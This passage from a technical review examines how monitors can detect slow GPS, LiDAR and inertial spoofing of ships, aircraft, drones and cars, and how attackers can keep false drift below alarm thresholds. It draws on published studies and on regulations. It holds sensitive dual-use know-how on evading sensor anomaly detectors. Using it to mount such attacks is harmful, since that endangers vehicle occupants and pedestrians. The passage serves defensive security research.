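In a long clean drive, however, M usually shrinks to almost nothing, because a few large multipliers balance many small ones. During an attack, M would then have to regain everything it had lost before it could trigger the alarm. The designer can prevent this by resetting M to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the monitor into a CUSUM of the logarithm of the multiplier. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1,000,000 frames between false alarms, or 28 hours at ten frames a second.

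Suppose an attack raises the score only to the level that one clean frame in ten reaches (p = 0.1). A single-frame test with a 5% false-alarm rate, like PoseGuard's, would never raise an alarm, but M would pass 1,000,000 after 31 frames, or about three seconds. The attacker could avoid the alarm by keeping p at 0.25 or above, so the monitor limits the size of a lasting undetected error in the same way as the allowance in CUSUM.

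The monitor is much less useful against a burst of three frames. For M to reach 1,000,000, each frame would have to multiply it by 100 on average. If all three frames are equally unusual, p must be 1 in 40,000 for each, and a single-frame test would already have raised the alarm. The designer would also need about 40,000 clean scores to measure a p that small.

The guarantee assumes that clean frames are independent and resemble the recorded ones. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because rain or a badly aligned camera can raise the score for many frames in a row. Using only one frame a second would reduce this problem, but detection would take half a minute instead of three seconds. Frames from an unfamiliar city may not resemble the recorded ones, and M would then rise without an attack.

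## Telling an attack from ordinary sensor drift

A cumulative test adds up the disagreement between a sensor and a reference, but the reference can drift too. If a false signal moves the way the reference normally drifts, collecting more data may not reveal it. Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this in June 2013, when they used false GPS signals to lead a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. According to the university, they wanted to find out how difficult such an attack is and how easily the sensors in the ship's command room could detect it.

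### A false ocean current

Wind and currents push a ship sideways. Crews usually estimate this push by comparing the GPS track with the compass heading and the speed through the water, so a slow false drift in GPS looks like a current. Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) designed the attack in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* to have this effect.

The captain saw the yacht's displayed position drift from the planned line and steered back. Each correction returned the displayed position to the line but took the yacht itself further from it, as happens in a car that follows false GPS positions. The captain kept the displayed position within 200 m of the line, while the yacht ended up about 700 m away from it.

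The change in heading is small. In one of Bhatti and Humphreys' simulations, a ship travelling at 8.2 m/s needed a correction of 1.4 degrees to offset a false sideways drift of 0.2 m/s. The yacht's captain and crew knew the attack was coming, but they were out of sight of land, and The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the course changes were too subtle for them to detect.

Near a coast, a ship's crew can compare radar echoes with the chart as an independent reference. But the two often don't match well even without an attack, because of tides, coarse charts and radar errors. Bhatti and Humphreys write that many crews therefore don't attempt the comparison or wouldn't trust it.

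### How long to wait between checks

Bhatti and Humphreys also built a detector that predicts the ship's position from its compass heading and speed, then compares the prediction with GPS at regular intervals. A slow drift never produces an unusual difference if the interval is too short, but a longer interval can give the attacker time to finish between two checks.

The table gives rough figures from their model of wind and current. It shows how far the ship typically strays from the prediction in each direction, and how large a difference the detector must allow to limit false alarms to one a month.

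| Time between checks | Typical natural error | Difference that raises an alarm | False drift of 0.1 m/s adds | False drift of 1 m/s adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80 m | 330 m | 60 m | 600 m |
| 100 minutes | 300 m | 1,060 m | 600 m | 6,000 m |

When checks are ten times as far apart, the false drift grows tenfold but the natural error grows less than fourfold, which makes the slow attack easier to detect. But the fast attack takes the ship 3 km off course in 50 minutes, so if checks are 100 minutes apart, it has an even chance of finishing before the next check.

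For a danger limit of 3 km and false drifts between 0.1 and 1 m/s, the best interval was about 100 minutes. Even at that interval, the worst attack had a 67% chance of pushing the ship beyond the limit undetected. The chance was above 90% for limits of 400 m or less and close to zero for limits of 7 km or more. If the crew accepted one false alarm a day instead of one a month, the 100-minute check could raise an alarm at about 700 m instead of 1,060 m.

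In early simulations, comparing with GPS once per interval detected attacks better than comparing several times. This is probably because a single comparison over a long interval adds up the drift along with its direction, while several shorter comparisons square each small piece of drift separately, which discards its direction.

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the detector on the yacht's recorded data, with a limit of 200 m and a check every 250 seconds. The yacht's speed sensor was not working, so they assumed a constant speed. The detector did not detect the slow first stage before the yacht was 200 m off course. In the next stage the false position drifted four times as fast, and the detector raised an alarm before 700 m for four of the five check timings they tried. They doubt that any detector limited to GPS and a ship's usual navigation sensors could catch the slow stage in time, and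 recommend adding a receiver that can detect false signals itself.

A car's tyres grip the road, so its dead reckoning drifts much less than a ship's. If the errors in the car's speed and heading change at random, they partly cancel out over time, so waiting longer makes an attack easier to tell from drift. Waiting does not help with a constant heading error, which moves the calculated position sideways at a steady rate, just as a gradual attack moves the GPS position.

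### Motion the attacker cannot copy

The position estimated from an inertial sensor drifts over minutes, but the sensor measures motion very accurately over a second or two. A false GPS signal can imitate the slow drift and still fail to match the vehicle's small, quick movements.

*An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) uses this to protect aircraft. (INS stands for inertial navigation system.) The monitor is a windowed test whose window keeps growing. It sums the squared, scaled residuals of a filter that combines satellite and inertial readings, and the alarm threshold rises with the number of readings.

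The team had previously found that an attacker who knew an aircraft's exact path could build up a dangerous error without triggering an alarm. But gusts move a real aircraft off its planned path, and the autopilot causes further movements when it responds to the false position. The inertial sensors register these movements immediately. The attacker has to track the aircraft to include them in the false signal, and tracking always has some error.

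The tracking errors act as extra noise. For one quantity, the sum of N clean squared residuals averages N, with a standard deviation of √(2N). If tracking errors raise the variance by a fraction f, the average of the sum rises by

f × √(N/2)

standard deviations. When the tracking errors are as large as the normal noise, f is 1 and the sum is three standard deviations too high after 18 readings. When f is 0.1, this takes 1,800 readings.

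The monitor mainly detects the attacker's imperfect tracking, because the sum is far less sensitive to the drift itself. A constant residual of 0.2 standard deviations raises the sum by three standard deviations only after about 11,000 readings, while an average of the signed residuals rises that much after 225.

A monitor that adds up squared residuals also reacts to mistakes in the designer's noise model. If the real variance is 10% higher than expected, 1,800 clean readings raise the sum as much as the weak tracking noise does. The longer the monitor adds up residuals, the more accurately the designer has to know the normal noise.

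Tanıl and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of a Boeing 747 on final approach. The monitor easily detected spoofing unless the attacker could track the aircraft almost perfectly and without delay, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

*Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) tests a detector on recordings of real driving in Austin, Texas, made with both consumer-grade and industrial-grade inertial sensors. The detector compares the inertial readings with the phase of the satellites' radio waves, which shows changes in distance to within millimetres. At this precision, even the jolts from an uneven road help to expose a false signal. The researchers added worst-case attacks to the recordings, and the detector found them within two seconds.

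Two seconds is quick enough to stop most of the gradual GPS attacks described so far. But according to an article in GPS World, the alarm thresholds were the largest values in the clean recordings, so those recordings do not show how often the detector would raise false alarms elsewhere. Clean data from streets between tall buildings also contained many more extreme values, and a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms there makes the detector less sensitive.

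*Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) shows that a spoofer who knows the vehicle's motion can weaken inertial checks.

### Why a common shift is invisible

Vehicles traveling together can also check GPS by measuring the distances between them. Park and Yoo studied this for groups of drones, entirely in simulation, in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026).

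Suppose two drones are 5 m apart, and false signals move both GPS positions 10 m east. The GPS positions are still 5 m apart, which agrees with the distance the drones measure by radio. The same is true of any number of drones if all their positions shift equally. A detector that uses only differences between positions receives the same data with or without the attack, so adding up those differences over time doesn't help it detect the attack.

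The simulations confirmed this. At most attack speeds, two existing distance-based detectors did no better than guessing. A more exact version of one of them flagged 1.7% of the attacks, although its false-alarm rate was set at 5%.

One absolute anchor is enough to detect a common shift. An absolute anchor is a position estimate that does not depend on GPS, for example from a camera that recognizes landmarks at known locations. If the GPS estimate has shifted 10 m east and the anchor has not, the two differ by 10 m.

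Each drone's inertial sensors can also reveal that something is wrong. A monitor that examined the drones' Kalman filter residuals after the flight detected all 20 attacks at each of four speeds, but it raised a false alarm in one of ten clean flights. The standard checks in the ArduPilot autopilot raised no alarm when eight simulated drones drifted 10 m off course.

An inertial alarm also does not provide the drones' correct positions. With anchors on four of the eight drones, Park and Yoo used the measured distances to locate the other four with a median error of 0.39 m. This worked when a quarter of the anchors gave false positions, but not when half did.

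### When the anchor drifts too

Anchors also have errors that change slowly. Suppose an anchor can drift by up to γ centimetres per second and a flight lasts T seconds. Even without an attack, the GPS and anchor readings may differ by up to γ × T centimetres at the end, so a detector that checks only the size of the difference needs a threshold at least that high to avoid false alarms.

In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the false GPS positions. If the attack starts at time s and moves GPS at speed v, the final disagreement is v × (T − s) − γ × T. It exceeds the allowed amount only if

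v > 2γ / (1 − s/T)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the attack must first cancel the anchor's drift and then exceed the limit. In the simulations, T was 80 seconds and s was 20, so the formula gives 2.67γ. Park and Yoo measured a limit of 2.66γ plus 1.3 cm/s, and they attribute the extra 1.3 cm/s to noise in the anchor's readings. The match is less exact than it looks, because they tested only five drift rates and the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.09 to 3.23.

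If the anchor drifts by 1 cm/s, an attack of about 4 cm/s could stay hidden and would shift the position by 2.4 m in 60 seconds. A shift of 0.895 m is enough to take a car off a local road, though a few metres may not matter to a drone in open air. To keep the hidden shift below 0.895 m with the same noise, the anchor would have to drift by less than 1 mm/s.

A detector that stores earlier readings can do better, because the attack alters how the disagreement changes over time. In this example, the anchor drifts at 1 cm/s, and an attack of 2 cm/s in the same direction starts after 20 seconds.

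| Time | GPS minus anchor, no attack | GPS minus anchor, with attack | Shift caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | −20 cm | −20 cm | 0 cm |
| 40 s | −40 cm | 0 cm | 40 cm |
| 60 s | −60 cm | +20 cm | 80 cm |
| 80 s | −80 cm | +40 cm | 120 cm |

The attack makes the final disagreement smaller, so the attacked flight would look more normal than the clean one in a test of the disagreement's size. But the disagreement, which had been falling by 1 cm/s, suddenly starts to rise by 1 cm/s. Park and Yoo found that anchor drift at half the attack's speed reduced the detection rate of a test without memory from 100% to zero, while CUSUM still detected the change.

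### Fitting the drift and the attack together

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the attack, Park and Yoo fit both causes at once:

disagreement = starting offset + drift × time + attack speed × time since the attack began

The last term is zero before the attack. The program tries each second as a possible starting time and keeps the one that fits the data best. The slope before that time gives the drift, and the change in slope afterward gives the speed of the attack.

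This works only if the program has enough data on the drift by itself. With at least about ten seconds of clean data, it estimated the starting time to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average, and the attack's speed to within 0.2 to 0.5 cm/s. With less, the average error in speed rose to about 10 cm/s, more than three times the fastest anchor drift in the tests.

If the attack begins at the same moment as the drift, the growth in disagreement between the two sensors has no bend. A disagreement that grows by 3 cm/s could be 3 cm/s of drift and no attack, or 1 cm/s of drift and 2 cm/s of attack. Both produce the same readings, so no amount of data from the same two sensors will tell them apart.

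The ten-second limit depends on how often the sensor reports. The simulation used ten readings a second, while Apollo receives one GPS position a second. At Apollo's rate, a designer fitting a straight line through independent readings would need about 22 seconds of clean data to measure the drift as precisely. GPS errors that persist from one reading to the next would lengthen this time.

The method also assumes that drift follows a straight line and that an attack has a single starting point. A car's heading error can change in a turn, which would put a bend in the disagreement even without an attack. An attacker can also make the bend less distinct by growing the false shift slowly at first and faster later. With this kind of shift, one of Park and Yoo's detectors took 33.4 seconds to raise an alarm instead of 5.9.

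Additional anchors help only if their errors are independent. When the simulated anchors failed together at a rate of 10%, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%. If all the anchors are the same type and shift equally, the data look the same as when GPS shifts. Park and Yoo identified the cause correctly in all 40 trials after adding one anchor of a different type.

Their method of locating the other drones needs a group of vehicles, so it does not help a car driving alone. Their analysis of the drift still applies to a single car because it involves only one GPS offset and one reference. The reference could be a LiDAR position or the distance to a lane marking. However, if the car calculates both from the same map, an error in the map affects both, so they count as only one independent reference.

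### Falling back on dead reckoning

Once a detector raises an alarm, the car can ignore the suspect sensor and continue by dead reckoning for a while. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) proposes this for attacks on LiDAR, in which false laser returns distort the car's position estimate. The defence compares the direction and speed of travel estimated from LiDAR with those from the inertial sensors and wheels. If a weighted sum of the two differences exceeds a threshold, the system switches to dead reckoning until the attack ends, then restarts LiDAR localization.

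Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and threshold on some simulated courses and tested them on two others. On both, 96% of the alarms were correct (precision 0.96) and the detector found 97% of what it should have flagged (recall 0.97). The false-alarm rate depends on these figures and on how much of the test data came from attacks. If half did, the detector would have raised false alarms on 4% of the clean data, and if a tenth did, on about 0.5%. The team also says that the best weights are hard to choose for an unknown route.

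The detector is better at catching abrupt errors than gradual ones. If the LiDAR position of a car travelling at 10 m/s drifts 0.895 m sideways over 20 seconds, the apparent direction of travel changes by only a quarter of a degree. The detector compares directions using a normalized inner product, which equals 1 when they agree and would fall only to 0.99999 here. The apparent speed would hardly change either. To catch such a drift, the detector would have to add up the sideways differences over time, but drift in the inertial sensors would then add up too.

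Nagata and colleagues show that switching to dead reckoning prevents large position errors, but they do not say how long a car can rely on it. Simple geometry shows how soon a heading error alone would use up a car's margin in its lane, about 0.29 m on an ordinary road and 0.74 m on a highway:

| Heading error | Ordinary road, 15 m/s | Highway, 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 degree | 1 s | 1 s |
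| Constant 0.1 degrees | 11 s | 14 s |
| Starts at zero, grows by 0.01 degrees per second | 15 s | 17 s |

With good sensors, dead reckoning can keep a car in its lane for roughly ten seconds, which is long enough to stop. Braking at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s takes ten seconds and 150 m, and a heading error of 0.1 degrees moves the car 26 cm sideways over that distance. An error of 1 degree would move it 2.6 m, so the car would also need a camera to stay in its lane.

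The driver or the control software has to know that the car has switched. Bhatti and Humphreys describe how a cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose in 1995, shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, but the crew did not notice and the autopilot followed the calculated position. The ship was 31 km off its track when it ran aground near Nantucket.

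Dead reckoning also preserves any error in its starting position, so if a gradual attack has already moved the estimate by half a metre, the car continues with that error. The system could instead start from a stored estimate that predates the attack, but dead reckoning would then also have to cover the time since that estimate. With a detection delay of 20 seconds, every heading error in the table would use up the margin before the car began to brake.

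## Whether an attack can be sustained against a moving car

An attacker also needs time. FusionRipper typically took tens of seconds to push a car off the road, but that evidence comes mainly from recorded drives, in which every false reading arrives as planned. On a real road, a false signal can miss the sensor or have a different effect from the one intended.

### What can interrupt an attack

In a 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues name continuity, the ability to cause an error in frame after frame, as one of the main obstacles. They rate an attack's continuity as high only if the attack works reliably in every frame, and at most medium if it fails in more than one frame in ten. If failures are independent, even an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames has only a 3% chance of succeeding in 32 frames in a row. At a 98% success rate, the chance is 52%.

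How far a failure sets the attacker back depends on the system. In the earlier worked example, each false GPS reading could move the estimate by 9.8 cm without failing the single-reading test. Suppose one false reading fails to arrive when the estimate is already 80 cm off. The genuine reading passes the test and pulls the estimate back by 8 cm, so the attacker loses almost two readings' worth of progress. A gap matters less with an object tracker because the tracker carries a false track forward by itself. But the review cites an experiment in which keeping up a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

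Attacks are also hard to control precisely because weather, lighting and sensor noise change the effect of a false signal. Attacks with lasers or infrared light must also stay aimed at the sensor. According to the review, GPS spoofing can achieve a precision of about a metre, but a car leaves a local road after drifting only 0.895 m. Random errors do not rule out a gradual attack, because they partly cancel out over many readings, and FusionRipper often succeeded despite them.

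Attackers also know less about a real car than researchers know about their test system. According to the review, one GPS attack may not be practical because its design relied on the victim's LiDAR data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, note that most studies let the attacker examine an identical device beforehand. During the attack, the attacker usually has to judge success by the system's outward behavior.

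Real driving software can also include steps that a test system leaves out. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and it may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. An attack that makes a parked car seem to pull out could therefore work on a research system but fail on Apollo.

The largest gap in the evidence is that only 4 of the review's 59 attacks on object detection or localization were tested against sensor fusion. An object that disappears from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera, so a successful attack on one sensor may not affect the car. The other 55 attacks might still work against fusion, since FusionRipper shows that fusion can fail. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that fusion cannot completely prevent sensor attacks.

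Some attacks might not have to last long enough to push the car out of its lane. Zhang and colleagues added an error of less than 1 m to a car's own position in recorded driving data. In one example, the software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. They tested this only on recorded data and gave no success rate, but the result suggests that a small position error can affect driving before the car has drifted far.

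### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

The most detailed field evidence concerns LiDAR. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) lists eight earlier physical studies, of which only three attacked a moving target, at 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested a real car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a closed private road. From the roadside, they tried to hide a pedestrian standing next to the lane from the car's LiDAR. The detection software did not control the car's driving.

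The tests covered two LiDAR models, each with its own detection software. The second model marks its laser pulses so that it can recognize their reflections. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, assuming the published success rates are miss rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | First model, attack | First model, no attack | Second model, attack | Second model, no attack |
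|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The attack clearly worked on the first model down to about 20 m, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding the driver's reaction time. Against the second model, it had no visible effect between 20 and 30 m, where the software missed the pedestrian just as often without it. The success rates at close range therefore mean little unless one subtracts the misses that occur without the attack.

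The car covers the stretch from 70 m to 20 m in 3 seconds at 60 km/h and in 18 seconds at 10 km/h. The attack on the first model hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames over that stretch at both speeds, so how long it lasted depended mainly on the car's speed. But the rates combine frames from four runs at each speed, so they don't show how often the pedestrian stayed hidden for a whole approach, which continuity requires.

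In a separate test, a small vehicle controlled by Autoware and travelling at 5 km/h hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. At 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. These tests show that such an attack can affect a vehicle's driving, at least at low speed and with LiDAR-based obstacle detection.

Other LiDAR tests also had conditions that favoured the attacker. *PhantomLiDAR*, a 2024 study of electromagnetic interference, hid objects with a success rate above 80%, but the moving car drove at less than 10 km/h and the attacker had to be within 4 m of its LiDAR. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) is closer to a gradual attack because it targets a vehicle's estimate of its own position to move the vehicle out of its lane. It assumes that the vehicle follows a known route and locates itself by LiDAR alone, so no other sensor corrects the error.

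### Multi-second attacks in ATLAS

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) used the earlier field results to simulate longer LiDAR attacks. Its benchmark adds false vehicles to recordings from Waymo's public dataset, or removes the data that show real ones. Each attack lasts 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and is followed by a clean period of the same length.

ATLAS cites a 2024 roadside test to justify this duration. That test was an early version of Sato and colleagues' experiment, so ATLAS does not provide independent evidence that an attacker can keep up the effect for several seconds. Its success rates for hiding vehicles also leave out frames in which the simulated attack failed to reach the sensor. They measure how the software handles bad data and do not test whether an attacker can keep reaching the sensor on a real road.

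The benchmark shows how long bad data affect the software. With a detector that combined four frames, a single false frame hid the target in about 47% of cases, and four in a row hid it in about 90%. After the next clean frame, the rate fell to about 15%, although three of the four frames in memory were still false. A detector that used 32 frames recovered similarly. Errors in this kind of memory disappear much sooner than errors in an uncorrected position estimate, so the attacker has to keep introducing new ones.

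ATLAS also tested one detector that combined LiDAR with a camera. In one version of the attack, the detector missed the target in every counted frame, even though the camera images were unaltered. This weakens the assumption that a second sensor automatically protects the car. But a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, so a slightly misplaced box could count as a successful attack even if it would still have made the car brake.

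All of these attacks made objects vanish or appear. Shifting an object by a few centimetres per frame would require finer control, and neither ATLAS nor Sato and colleagues' field tests included such an attack.

### False GPS signals during real driving

GPS attacks have lasted longer than LiDAR attacks in tests with moving vehicles. A radio signal covers a wide area, so the attacker does not have to keep a narrow beam on a small sensor. Abrar and colleagues' rover received real spoofing signals for 300 seconds at a time, though at least one of those attacks was abrupt. The yacht attack also used real signals.

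| Sensor and effect | Setting | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR, pedestrian hidden | Closed road, car at 60 km/h | About 3 s |
| LiDAR, pedestrian hidden | Closed road, car at 10 km/h | About 18 s |
| LiDAR, car hidden | Outdoors, everything stationary | 15 s |
| LiDAR, objects hidden or added | Simulated attack on recorded drives | 3.2 s |
| GPS, false position | Real signals, small rover | 300 s |
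| GPS, gradual false position | Simulated attack on recorded drives | Up to 2 min |
| Camera, vehicle shifted | Simulated attack on recorded drives | 3 frames |

The tests with full-sized road vehicles are less informative about how long an attack can be sustained. *Tackling the GPS Signal Jamming Problem for Driverless Cars* (Engineering & Technology, 2019) reports that engineers at the Southwest Research Institute moved an automated vehicle 10 m off course on a test track. Their equipment was on the vehicle, so they did not have to follow it or keep a signal on it from outside.

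*GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2023) describes a demonstration in which the security company Regulus Cyber used false GPS signals to make a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot suddenly slow down and leave the main road. This shows that such signals can affect a production car, but the change was sudden rather than gradual, and causing a wrong turn with false navigation data requires much less precision than causing a slow drift out of the lane.

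### Interference on public roads

Drivers in several countries got false or missing GPS positions in 2026. In Israel, the navigation app Waze wrongly placed some drivers in Lebanon, in Jordan or at sea, according to Globes' *Waze still leading drivers astray in north* (2026). The army was disrupting GPS to protect the country from drones. In Poland, the National Institute of Telecommunications recorded large-scale disruption on about 70% of days in May and June, as 24tv.ua's *Дроны падают, корабли теряют ориентацию* reports.

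Autogo began commercial robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi in March 2026, while the Iran war was disrupting GPS across the region. In The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026), a company representative says that the cars compare GPS with cameras and LiDAR and discard false signals. The company gives no figures for how often this happened or how large the errors were. A position in the wrong country is easy to reject, so safe driving under these conditions is weak evidence that the cars would detect errors of a few centimetres per reading.

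Frequent interference can also make a targeted attack harder to recognize. In July 2026, stations in the Polish region of Pomerania recorded almost 90 hours of disruption, according to 24tv.ua. A car there could have raised a GPS alarm on many days without anyone targeting it. If the car then ignores GPS, it loses one reference for checking its LiDAR or camera.

Ars Technica's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) reports that criminals in the United States are spoofing GPS to steal cargo. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026) explains that spoofing can make a tracking system show cargo somewhere other than its real location. This deceives the people watching the shipment and can work without changing how the truck drives. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory team that built the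 tool is still planning research into how common spoofing is in trucking.

Neither these reports nor the other research discussed here documents a deliberate gradual attack that steered a road vehicle off course. This suggests that such attacks are not a common cause of recognized accidents. It is weaker evidence that they never happen, because a slow drift out of the lane can look like a software fault or a driver's mistake. If investigators recognized one such attack in ten, for example, and five occurred, there would be a 59% chance that they missed all five. To identify an attack after a crash, they would need stored sensor readings and residuals from before it.

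### Authenticated satellite signals

Authentication checks where a signal came from, so a slower drift does not help a forged signal pass. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, offers authentication in two parts because a receiver calculates its position from both the message each satellite sends and the time the signal takes to arrive.

The first service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. It authenticates the navigation message but not its arrival time, and an error of about 3 nanoseconds in that time changes the measured distance by 1 m. A genuine message that arrives at the wrong time can therefore still contribute to a false position.

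The second service, the Signal Authentication Service, protects the time measurement with an encrypted signal. Receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to calculate their positions on 16 September 2026, during a two-hour test with five satellites. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the first real-world positioning with the service. Validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational. ESA expects the two services together to stop a wide range of spoofing attacks.

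It is unclear how many cars can use OSNMA. The chip maker Qualinx said in June 2026 that compatible receivers had so far served mainly expensive, high-end applications. Qualinx was announcing a cheaper chip, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize this. Inside GNSS also says that in early 2026 attention moved from launching the service to getting manufacturers and operators to use it. A car that combines authenticated Galileo signals with unauthenticated GPS signals needs a rule for when the two disagree. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* says that a future version of OSNMA will also help to authenticate GPS messages.

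### Several antennas

A receiver with several antennas can detect false signals without any change to the satellites. *Literature Review of PNT and GNSS Threats and Vulnerabilities to HATS* (Ahmed, 2022) lists multiple antennas, inertial sensors and signal-quality checks among the defences well suited to automated vehicles.

Suppose a car has two antennas 1 m apart, one in front of the other. A signal from straight ahead reaches the front antenna about 3 nanoseconds before the rear one, while a signal from directly overhead reaches both at once. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, so the difference in arrival times varies from one satellite to another. If the false signals all come from one transmitter, they have the same time difference, however slowly the false position moves.

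Reflections make this comparison harder in a city. An attacker with several transmitters could also imitate signals from more than one direction, but would then have to keep more equipment coordinated around a moving car. The method protects only satellite positioning, so it would not help against false LiDAR or camera data.

### What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the EU and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type, reduce them and watch for new attacks once the vehicles are on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed GNSS messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. It calls for vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages. This check suits satellite signals better than cameras or LiDAR, because light reflected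 from a pedestrian has no digital signature to verify.

The international engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry out such a risk assessment. One of its methods is to rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment it requires. Most of the obstacles to a gradual attack fit into these categories.

Neither document sets a maximum undetected drift, a detection delay or a false-alarm rate. A manufacturer could therefore conclude that a gradual attack is too difficult to be a serious risk, and keep a single-reading test. That conclusion can become outdated as attacks improve. Physical LiDAR attacks on moving targets had reached only 5 km/h before Sato and colleagues tested theirs at 60 km/h.
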